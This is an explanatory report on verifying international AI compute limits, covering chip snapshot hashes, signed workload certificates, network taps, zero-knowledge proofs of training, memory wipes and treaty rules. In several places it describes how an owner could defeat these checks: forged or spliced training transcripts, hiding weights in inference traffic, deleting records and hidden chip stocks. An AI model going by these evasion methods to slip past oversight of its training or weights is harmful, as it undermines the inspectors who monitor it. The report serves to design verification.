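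The fingerprint is called a hash. A program calculates it from a file, and changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If a developer hands over a hash today and the file next year, an inspector can recalculate the hash and see whether the file has changed. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, however large the file is.

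### Snapshots at random moments

Much of this work starts from a scheme Shavit proposed in 2023. During training, each chip holds a slice of the latest weights. The chip's firmware would interrupt the computation at random moments, copy the slice to the owner's storage and calculate its hash. It would save the hash in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, or send it to a server the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could prepare for them.

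In Shavit's main example, a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. This produces about 37 hashes a year, which take up little more than a kilobyte, so a chip could easily store them for its whole working life.

An inspector would draw chips at random from a register of all the owner's chips. The inspector would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in the building could send the chips to a neutral site. For every hash, the owner would have to produce the matching slice of weights and a training transcript, which consists of the data, settings and checkpoints that led to those weights. A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one.

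The scheme works only if the owner can't replace the firmware. Manufacturers can make chips that run only firmware they have signed, and NVIDIA once used such a mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat this protection, but expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways that an inspector would notice.

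### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips, s, that inspectors must check in each inspection period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of catching the run that inspectors want | 0.9 |
| H | Size of run that the rules forbid | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
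| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (10^15 per second) |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 |
| C | Number of chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Days between inspections | 30 |

At full speed, a run of this size takes about 115,000 chip-days. To finish it in 30 days, the owner needs at least 3,819 chips, or 3.8% of the stock. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of taking at least one snapshot during the run, so a chip drawn at random has a 3.6% chance of holding a hash from the run. If inspectors draw 62 chips, they have about a 10% chance (0.964^62) of finding no such hash.

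Checking 62 chips a month comes to roughly 750 a year. Shavit gives 771, and a common approximation for the logarithm would explain the difference.

Inspectors need to make more checks when there are more chips, and fewer when the runs they are trying to catch are larger. For the same 100,000 chips, catching runs of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would take only 60 checks a year. A government could also spread a run over many companies, so an international agency would have to treat all the world's chips as a single pool. Shavit estimated that this would take about 232 inspectors for ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors at the time. Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million frontier chips. If all of them were three times as fast as an H100, the same calculation would give about 470 inspectors.

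Because the hashes last, inspectors could come much later. If they visited once, a year after the 30-day run, they would still need to check only 62 chips, as long as the owner still had all the chips. But an owner could instead do the run on 314 chips over a year. To catch that in one visit, inspectors would have to check about 730 chips, almost as many as they would check in a year of monthly visits.

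The formula gives a 90% chance of catching a run only if the run uses at least 2H FLOP, so runs just above the limit of H are more likely to be missed. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't show that the run broke the limit, because the owner could have stopped there. Inspectors can fix this by halving H in the formula, which raises the number of chips in the example to about 126 a month.

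### Checking a transcript by repeating parts of the training

An owner who had done a forbidden run might invent a transcript of a permitted one. To test transcripts, Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let developers prove that a model was theirs.

The developer saves a checkpoint after every k training steps. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first of each pair, and trains for k steps on the data in the transcript. The result should be close to the second checkpoint. It won't be identical, because chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time and so round them differently. The inspector accepts the segment if

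distance between the recorded and repeated weights < ε,

where ε allows for this normal variation.

Repeating ten segments out of 500 takes 2% of the original computation, which is still a lot for a very large run. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it is 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a whole run. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 116 days at full speed to do that much computation. If the developer saved checkpoints ten times as often, repeating each segment would take a tenth of the computation, but the checkpoints would take up ten times as much storage.

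The owner may not want inspectors to see the data or the model. Shavit suggests repeating the computation on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The owner would first give the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, then load the real files into this cluster. The inspectors would learn whether the files matched the hashes and passed the tests.

Researchers have found several ways to make a false transcript pass the original test. One is to join pieces of different runs, so that only the joins are false. If one segment in 500 is false, a verifier who repeats ten segments at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Other attacks use specially chosen data or starting weights, or code that does something other than ordinary training.

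Baker and colleagues collect possible defences:

- The starting weights and the order of the data must come from a random process that inspectors can check.
- Inspectors run cheap tests on every segment, for instance looking for sudden jumps in the weights.
- Each checkpoint should remember the data it saw most recently better than older data.
- Inspectors check that the code has the normal structure of a training program.

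Shavit adds that the owner could hash the data and settings before training starts. The owner doesn't yet know which weights the chip will capture in a snapshot, so it can't prepare a false transcript that leads to them. It is unclear how to extend this to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during the run. Fixing a random data order in advance fails there for the same reason.

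These defences make forgery harder, but nobody has proved that they make it impossible, and researchers have done only limited experiments on them. Shavit's problem is also harder than the one Jia and colleagues studied, in which the forger had stolen a model and didn't know how its developer had trained it. A state hiding a forbidden run knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computation on a forgery than it used on the run. Inspectors do have one advantage, because the owner must commit to a transcript before knowing which tests the inspectors will use.

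### Certificates signed by the chips

A chip could sign a statement about its own work, such as "this code and this data produced this model", instead of saving raw snapshots. Baker and colleagues call this a workload certificate. The chip signs it with a secret key that the owner can't read. It also uses secure boot, which lets it start only with approved system software, to stop the owner from switching off the signing.

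A certificate is useful against a secret run only if the owner can't hide the certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, so that a missing certificate would leave a gap in the count. Each certificate could also record how many chip-hours the work took, which would give inspectors signed figures for the accounting of chip time described earlier.

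The certificates are small, but the owner must also keep the models, data and logs in case inspectors want to test the claims in the certificates. The approved software has to identify which parts of a chip's memory contain weights, even if the owner has tried to disguise them. Nobody has solved that problem yet, and the overhead of a full version is unknown. A limited version is already available as open-source software. The UK AI Security Institute has also used related security features in a pilot project with Anthropic to run safety tests on confidential material.

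Everyone relying on the certificates has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the approved software. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Software patches usually can't fix a hardware flaw, so a serious one might require replacing the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. The larger problem between the United States and China may be that each would have to trust chips that the other could have designed or modified.

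### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, avoid the need to trust the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would hash the traffic in small groups of packets and send the inspectors only the hashes. The owner would keep the traffic itself.

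Inspectors could later choose any hash and demand the data behind it. The owner would load the data into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre, which would check the data against the hash and then repeat the work. If the data were a user's question and the answer, the declared model should give the same answer again. If the owner had misreported one record in every 1,000, inspectors who checked 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were in total.

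The owner and the inspectors don't need to trust the same processor. The hashes travel along an optical fibre, and a simple glass splitter sends a copy of the light to each side. The owner can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the splitter isn't leaking anything else, and the inspectors can check that the owner hasn't changed them. This matters because researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI.

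Cankaya also describes dividing the isolated computers into at least three groups from different suppliers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. A result could leave only if all the groups agreed. The powerful machines that repeat the work would not receive the owner's claimed answer, so a compromised machine couldn't copy it.

Both sides would still have to trust the building's physical security, because the record is complete only if no data can leave by an unrecorded route. Guards and sensors would have to watch for hidden cables, radio signals and people carrying drives.

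An owner could also hide other data in the traffic itself, using the small differences that can appear when a model answers the same question twice. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, an owner could get a large model out of the building this way in less than three days. Making the chips give exactly repeatable answers would close much of this gap, and some developers have made progress on that.

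Taps at the edge of a cluster record inference much better than training, because most training traffic stays inside the cluster. If the finished weights stayed inside too, inspectors might still notice answers that the declared model could not have given. They could also look for missing chip time, but a 10^26 FLOP run uses only about 3% of what 100,000 chips can do in a year.

Taps between the servers would capture training traffic directly, but they would have to handle far more data. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would produce almost 780,000 terabytes in 90 days, so inspectors would have to rely on random samples.

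The complete system is still a concept, though some of its parts are in everyday use. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya wants the complete system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

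### Proofs that keep the training secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A developer could use one to show that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without revealing the model or the data.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training have long looked far too expensive. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that they would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the developer's extra cost could be only 2% to 10%, mainly because the proof would check samples of the work instead of repeating all of it.

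Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, its starting weights and the dataset. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. Each step's hashes link to those of the step before, so nobody can change an old one without breaking the chain. An auditor then picks a step and some of the numbers in its results at random. The developer repeats that step and proves that the numbers follow from the design, data and weights covered by the published hash. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, a random check of 4,605 numbers has about a one in 10^20 chance of missing every error.

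A developer could still make up a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. So in this design, an auditor's tap also hashes the traffic between servers, and the two sets of hashes have to match. In a cheaper version, the developer's own network cards hash the traffic, but then the auditor has to trust the cards' firmware.

Most of the overhead comes from making the chips calculate in exactly the same order every time, so that a repeated step gives identical numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put this at 1.6% to 8.2%, based on a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. They estimate that the hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5%. Large runs often split single layers between the chips in a server, which makes exact repetition much harder, and the total estimate of 2% to 10% doesn't include the overhead from this.

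The developer could also declare a maximum number of FLOP in advance. Each step's proof would add to a running total, and the system could not produce a valid proof once the total went over the maximum. The combined proof would be about 200 kilobytes. An inspector could keep it indefinitely and check it again after the developer had deleted everything else, which none of the other designs allows.

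No prototype exists. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest, they think, is proving the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each weight should change. Earlier systems have proved single steps of fine-tuning for models with up to 13 billion weights, but using simplified arithmetic that differs from the chips' own. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights on each token, such as Open Athena's, so many of the largest current runs would fall outside it.

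Even a perfect proof about a declared run can show only that the declaration is correct, not that it is complete, because the chips may also have done undeclared work. Inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

### How long would the owner have to keep the data?

| Design | Record that lasts | What the owner must keep | Who or what inspectors must trust | Estimated overhead | Stage in 2026 |
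|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Hashes on the chip or a server | Weight slices and training transcripts | Chip firmware, backed by inspections for tampering | Not yet measured | Proposal |
| Workload certificates | Signed statements | Models, data and logs, for later tests | Chip designer, manufacturer and system software | Unknown for a full version | Limited open-source version |
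| Network taps | Hashes of traffic | The traffic itself | Their own equipment and the building's security | Storage under 1% of the data centre's cost | Concept, with some parts in use |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hashes, then a short proof | Weights and data until the proof is finished | The mathematics and a tap | 2% to 10% of training cost | Proposal |

Training transcripts are cheap to store. On the 504-chip cluster that Lablup studied, stored data grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days. Cankaya and colleagues price a 28-terabyte drive at €500, so the 19 drives needed to hold that data would cost €9,500. The cluster's chips would cost about $15 million at $30,000 each.

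For a model with 405 billion weights, one copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes. If a run takes 1.25 million steps over 90 days, storing the weights from every step would require about a million terabytes and €18 million of drives. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who assume the run itself costs $100 million, would have the developer keep only the latest 100 steps. Those take up 81 terabytes and cover about ten minutes of training.

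The developer could more sensibly answer questions about an old step by keeping occasional checkpoints and enough information to repeat the training from them exactly. An archive with one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, including the running statistics, would take up about 7,000 terabytes and require drives costing roughly €130,000.

User traffic takes up more space. Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit for 100,000 chips that serve users at full capacity all year. The inspectors would collect 200,000 terabytes of hashes, and the owner would have to store 1.26 million terabytes of traffic, at a cost of about €22.5 million. Storing five years of traffic would cost about €110 million, or almost 4% of the price of the chips. The real figures could be far lower, because the estimate assumes that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging and gets its own hash.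 Inspectors would collect less data if tokens were hashed in groups, and the owner could save space by compressing the traffic.

The groups of tokens can't be too small. If each hash covered only one token, an inspector could identify it by hashing every possible token and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

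Privacy may limit storage more than cost does. User traffic can include medical records or government secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing traffic for perhaps only a few days, letting large customers keep their own data, or saving just a random sample that inspectors choose from the hashes. All of these would make the archive less useful for investigating the past. If traffic were stored for only a few days, inspectors would have to make their challenges almost immediately. A 1% sample would still let them estimate how honest the owner had been overall, but they would be missing 99% of the traffic from any particular afternoon that a witness later named.

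A long archive also lets inspectors test it again with better software. Cankaya points out that a cheater would have to anticipate what future tests might find. But repeating a computation exactly may require the same type of chip, and a company typically replaces its chips after about five years. Inspectors would have to keep some old chips working or write software that imitates them.

### What the records would leave out

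None of these systems can record work that finished before they were installed. They might still expose an old model if its owner keeps using it. To train it further on monitored chips, the owner would need a valid transcript starting from random weights, which a secret run wouldn't have. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that every model in large-scale use should have a declared training history. An owner could avoid both checks by using the model only on unmonitored chips, or by not using it.

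Unmonitored chips leave no record either, and 1% of the world's frontier AI chips could perform the 10^26 FLOP of the earlier examples in six days. Shavit warns that many chips already in use lack the necessary security features and that governments may not be able to find them all. Some newer chips would also need exemptions because they run climate models or other programs that have no weights to save. The scheme could then show only that the monitored chips had not done a forbidden run.

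A hash also becomes almost useless if the owner loses the data behind it. It still shows that some data existed at a certain time, but inspectors can't use its 32 bytes to recover the data or to tell whether the data came from a forbidden run, a permitted one or a failed experiment. Drives fail and companies close, so some losses will be innocent, and a treaty would need rules for handling them. Keeping copies in several places would prevent most accidental losses, but the owner of a forbidden run could still delete every copy.

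## How should a treaty be written if past runs cannot be found later?

Treaty writers can rely less on finding old training runs by requiring monitoring while the chips are working, treating missing records as a violation, and limiting how many chips a state may keep outside monitored sites. All of these rules have drawbacks, and none of them covers training done before it takes effect.

Most of the choices appear in two proposals. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the development of more capable general AI until somebody can make it safe, possibly for decades. *AI 2040*, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is a scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A, under which the United States and China would watch each other's data centres and keep developing AI at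 an agreed pace.

### How long can inspectors look away?

An observation gap is a period when nobody outside the operator's control is recording what a site's chips do. A gap is safe if it is shorter than the time the chips would need, at full speed, to finish a forbidden run. That time is calculated from the compute ceiling, as before.

The table is calculated for chips that perform 10^15 FLOP per second. It compares the earlier results for a limit of 10^26 FLOP with the much shorter gaps under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

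| Accelerators | Longest safe gap, limit of 10^26 | Longest safe gap, limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,157 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

These times apply to the total of all gaps between inspections, because a run can pause and resume. Suppose inspectors visit a site with 10,000 chips every 90 days, under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Although each gap is shorter than the 116 days needed to reach the limit, the operator could train for 90 days, hide a checkpoint on a drive during the visit, and then resume. By the end of the second gap, the run could have reached about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A visit resets the count only if the inspectors can establish what the chips did since the last visit, or ensure that no results from that period survive.

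A treaty should therefore limit unobserved computation in FLOP instead of fixing a number of days between visits. A fixed interval can become unsafe as soon as the owner adds chips or installs faster ones. The limit should also cover all of a state's sites together, since they could split a training run between them. The safe gap between visits would be 116 days for one unobserved site of 10,000 chips, but 12 days for ten such sites.

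Inspectors would have to monitor the largest sites almost continuously. Under the stricter limit, if a camera failed overnight at a site with a million chips, there would be enough time for dozens of forbidden runs.

The MIRI draft therefore requires continuous verification at every cluster larger than 16 H100s, using methods such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. If these can't show that the chips are doing only permitted work, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The draft's commentary cites as precedents the IAEA, which uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world, and American regulators, who station two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

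Switching chips off could interrupt services that millions of people use, perhaps only because a sensor broke. Governments may worry more about spying. To reassure them, the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automatic methods there. Militaries may not agree otherwise, but this also makes their data centres the obvious places to hide a run.

Inspectors can't continuously monitor a site they don't know about, so such a site has gone unmonitored since it opened. To check suspected sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice. The host government has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In that time, about 12,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, and an operator could delete every checkpoint in much less time. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site while they wait. This would make it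 harder to remove drives, but the operator could still send a model out over the network.

### Making missing records a violation

If nobody monitors the chips while they run, inspectors need reliable records afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps, but an owner could defeat them by deleting the data behind the hashes the taps record, so a treaty has to make deletion unattractive.

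A treaty could make record-keeping a duty. An owner who couldn't produce the data behind a hash would then be in breach, even if nobody could prove a forbidden run. Tax law often works this way. A company that has lost its accounts may face a penalty even if nobody can show that it owes more tax. Daley describes a similar arrangement for AI, in which national laws require operators to produce tamper-evident records and a jointly run secretariat compares them with chip inventories.

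Inspectors would normally have to show that a run took place, which they often can't do once it is over. A treaty that requires record-keeping instead makes the owner show what the chips did. It could go further and allow an adverse inference, meaning inspectors may assume that missing data would have revealed a violation.

The MIRI draft includes a narrower presumption. It treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks the treaty's training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This settles the question of motive once inspectors have found a violation, but it doesn't help them if they find only an empty archive.

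The penalty for losing records is hard to set. If it is much lighter than the penalty for being caught with a forbidden model, an owner who trained one will delete the records and accept the lighter penalty. But if the two penalties are equal, the treaty punishes a company with faulty storage as heavily as one that trained a forbidden model.

Backup copies reduce this problem by making accidental losses rare. Suppose an archive fills 19 drives and 1% of drives fail each year. With one copy, an honest owner has a 17% chance of losing something during the year. With two copies in different places, data is lost only if both drives holding it fail, so the chance falls to about 0.2%.

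Suppose there are 900 honest owners and ten dishonest ones who delete their records. If everyone keeps one copy, about 156 honest owners lose data too, so only 6% of the owners with missing records are guilty. If everyone keeps two copies, fewer than two honest owners lose data, and about 85% of the owners with missing records are guilty. Missing data is therefore good evidence of guilt only if the treaty also requires backups.

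Sabotage is a danger as well as drive failure. If missing data counts as evidence of guilt, a rival government could attack a state's archive to frame it. A third copy in a neutral country would help, and the state could encrypt it so that the host couldn't read it. But the state could then claim to have lost the key, and the treaty would have to treat a lost key like any other loss of data.

It may be fairer to treat a lost record as an observation gap that inspectors discover late. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a site with 100,000 chips and no other gaps could lose a total of up to 12 days of records without leaving room for a forbidden run. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the allowance is only 2.8 hours, which even a well-run company might exceed. If a site loses more than its allowance, the treaty could require the owner to accept closer monitoring or a supervised wipe of its systems. These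 measures reduce the danger from a hidden run without anyone having to declare the owner guilty.

The records also need to be detailed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, provide too little information to expose secret development. More detailed records take up more storage and reveal more if they leak.

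How long owners should keep records depends on how long a hidden model would be worth having. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 10^26 FLOP from about four years earlier, and records from the older run would matter much less. But the draft bans the research behind this progress. If the ban works, an illegal model will keep its lead for longer, and owners may have to keep the records for decades.

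### Limiting chips instead of runs

Chips, buildings and power supplies are still there when an inspector arrives, so a limit on them is easier to check than a limit on training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two more reasons to focus on hardware: computing power is measurable, and only a few companies have large amounts of it.

Arms control has often worked this way. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and listed by name the ones that navies had to scrap. The START I treaty of 1991 limited American and Soviet warheads along with the missiles and bombers that carry them.

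The MIRI draft applies the idea to the whole chip supply. States must move all but the smallest clusters into declared buildings, and a factory has to stop making AI chips if inspectors can't track its output. The treaty's governing council can also cap yearly production, partly to stop a state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

A cap on chips could replace monitoring only if it were extremely low. To prevent a state from completing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, the cap would have to keep it below about 3,200 chips, which would need about 4.4 MW of power under the earlier assumptions. Companies already have millions of chips and need most of them to serve their users. A higher, more realistic cap would still leave a state fewer chips to hide and lengthen the time it needed to catch up after leaving the treaty.

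Hardware limits also weaken as algorithms improve. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argues that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on electricity weaken too, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient training and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would check this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. This is harder than counting chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can do important research, and their work may leave even less evidence than a training run.

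### What happens to the chips that nobody finds?

The two plans differ most in how they deal with hidden chips.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Slow it down, with superintelligence in about 2040 |
| Large training runs | Bans runs above 10^24 FLOP; inspectors must approve those above 10^22 | Go ahead at monitored sites, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
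| Existing chips | Clusters above 16 H100s go to declared sites | Almost all go to sites that both countries audit |
| New algorithms | Bans research that advances towards superintelligence | Slows progress and makes ideas public |
| Hidden chips | Treats any unmonitored cluster above the size limit as a violation | Assumes that a small share will escape |

According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by looking for large data centres and following customer records. The group expects a state using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The monitored projects would have far more computing power and could use that time to make advanced AI safe.

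A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate, made with 80% confidence. If China began preparing a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate for a secret project was 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of detection. At full speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 19 hours and 10^24 in 11 minutes.

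Hidden chips on that scale would defeat the MIRI draft. Its commentary argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of the total. Plan A depends on the share of chips that are hidden, and in its scenario the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so even 1.5 million hidden ones would be less than 1%.

Plan A's argument is weaker if the hidden project can use what the monitored ones learn. The AI Futures Project expects algorithms to spread to secret projects, so its plan holds back algorithmic progress and lets computing power grow. *Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra computing power "dry tinder" because states could quickly redirect it to the research that the agreement had prevented if the agreement collapsed. The post suggests exploring a version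 that limits computing power instead, which would also be easier to enforce.

A treaty could realistically collapse. *Introducing Plan A* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, but a government that had decided to race for superintelligence might refuse. The draft's commentary cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed.

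Neither plan could take full effect immediately. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The MIRI draft relies on inspectors at first because, by its estimate, ideal security features for chips would take two to five years.

### Wiping memory between gaps

If hidden training can continue from one observation gap to the next, inspectors could try to destroy whatever the operator would need to resume it. Plan A includes memory wipes for this purpose. An inspector would make the operator erase its machines' memory and then load only approved software and models.

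The inspector can check the erasure without trusting the operator's hardware. *Memory Wipes*, written by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo Design, describes a method in which the inspector supplies enough random numbers to fill the entire memory and then asks for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so an operator who returns them all correctly had no room to keep anything else. The inspector must generate the numbers from a truly random source. If they came from a short formula, the operator could store the formula and recreate the numbers when asked.

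The goal is to wipe servers in minutes. In an initial test, Amodo Design reportedly needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack of servers and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. That space could hold about 100 models with a trillion weights each, at one byte per weight. Keeping solid-state drives out of the racks might bring the time below an hour, but inspectors would then have to control the drives separately.

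The speed of wipes matters because large sites would need them often. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a site with a million chips could work unobserved for at most 28 hours between wipes. It would spend 46% of its time on wipes if each took 24 hours, but less than 1% if each took ten minutes.

Inspectors would have to wipe all connected machines at the same time, because otherwise one machine could hold another's data until the wipe was over. They would also need to control what enters the site afterwards, since an operator could take a checkpoint away on a drive and bring it back the next day. Wipes therefore work best in a closed building with few connections, and they work only against runs that need those particular machines.

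A wipe can also destroy the best evidence of a violation. An engineer may have forgotten to delete a checkpoint, so inspectors should search the storage before anyone overwrites it with random numbers, and keep hashes of what they find. A guilty state might welcome a quick wipe, because it would destroy the proof while the state kept another copy of the model elsewhere.

### How should the treaty treat earlier runs?

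Outsiders will have monitored few of the training runs done before a treaty takes effect. States could list those runs, but nobody could check that the lists were complete. Even if the world's 20.2 million frontier chips were each only as fast as an H100, they could perform 6.4 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. If reliable records covered 99.9% of that work, the remaining 0.1% would still be enough for six runs of 10^26 FLOP.

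| Approach | What a state must do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Declare earlier runs by a deadline, without penalty | Governments have less reason to lie | It rewards states that rushed to train models before the deadline |
| Registration | Submit a hash of every existing model above a certain size | A state can't later pass off a new model as an old one | Other states can't tell whether somebody has left a model out |
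| Silence | Nothing | Negotiators avoid an early argument about the past | A state can call any model that inspectors find an old one |

Registration is the most useful of these for later inspections. Suppose inspectors find an unfamiliar model five years into the treaty. Its weights don't show when it was trained, so if the treaty doesn't cover earlier models, the state can claim that this one is six years old. Under registration, the state would have had to submit the model's hash before the deadline, and nobody can calculate the hash of a model that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors wouldn't need to date the model, because a large unregistered one would be a violation at any age.

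An owner could still register an old model and secretly keep training it. The hash would change, but comparing the weights would not show how much training the owner had added.

Registration would work better with an amnesty, since a government won't register a model if doing so could lead to punishment. Registration with an amnesty would still tempt states to train as much as they can before the deadline. Negotiators could set an earlier cut-off, such as the day talks began, but they would then have to decide which models were trained before that date, and the evidence for this is usually missing.

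The MIRI draft does the least to address past runs. Its articles don't require anyone to list earlier runs or register old models. It counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. MIRI estimates that 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so MIRI considers it infeasible to stop people from using them. The lower limit is a sensible way to restrict what states can build on old models, but inspectors could apply it more easily if they had a register of those models.

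Inspectors should be in place at the largest sites before the treaty's limits take effect, because a run completed before monitoring begins may not be found later. The draft gives states 120 days after it takes effect to move their chips to declared sites. In that time, 10,000 unmonitored chips could perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. Its commentary suggests that states could deal with sites above 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. But 100,000 chips could still perform 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in ten days.

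### Protecting witnesses and handling unclear findings

Witnesses may provide the only good evidence of a run at an undeclared site. The MIRI draft would cancel any contract that stops someone from reporting a violation, and would treat retaliation against witnesses or their families as a violation. States would have to grant witnesses asylum and arrange safe travel for them. The United States has passed similar laws, including one in 1949 that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families and one in 1992 that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

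These promises are worth most to people who can leave the country. A government could charge those who can't leave with an invented, unrelated crime, and other states would struggle to prove retaliation. Some governments may also refuse to sign a treaty that rewards their citizens for acts those governments consider treason. According to the draft's own commentary, payments could look like bribes to defect.

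The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. But a researcher is unlikely to describe a secret run in front of an official from the government that ordered it. Baker and colleagues suggest private meetings of equal length, which would protect witnesses better.

Inspectors will often find suspicious evidence that has several possible explanations. Daley describes an agreement in which the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. In the MIRI draft, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include military strikes.

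The council's rules are a serious weakness. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to a challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the Convention's Executive Council vote to stop it. An AI treaty would need a rule closer to that one.

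Governments could agree on a first response to each common kind of finding. If records were missing, the chips' owner might have to produce a backup within a week or switch the chips off. If a third of a site's chips were new, the owner might have to show where the old ones went. If inspectors found an unregistered model, its owner would have to provide a training transcript.

More severe responses should require stronger evidence. Suspicion might justify closing part of a data centre for a week, but empty drives should not justify bombing one. Fixed rules let a state work out how much suspicious behaviour it can get away with, but they also leave governments less room to excuse an ally and condemn a rival for the same thing.

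### How much certainty is enough?

None of these rules would remove all doubt, and people who study verification disagree about how much doubt a treaty can tolerate.

The MIRI draft is the strictest, because its writers believe that superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody can be allowed to build it even once. If one hidden run could be enough to cause this, even a small yearly risk of missing such a run matters, because a 2% chance each year adds up to 18% over ten years and 33% over twenty. A treaty meant to last decades would therefore need much better verification than one meant to last five years.

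In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, warn against designing verification around the worst case. They observe that governments can never fully dismiss frightening possibilities when a technology has consequences this large, and that fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning. They also think politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and expect the same for AI.

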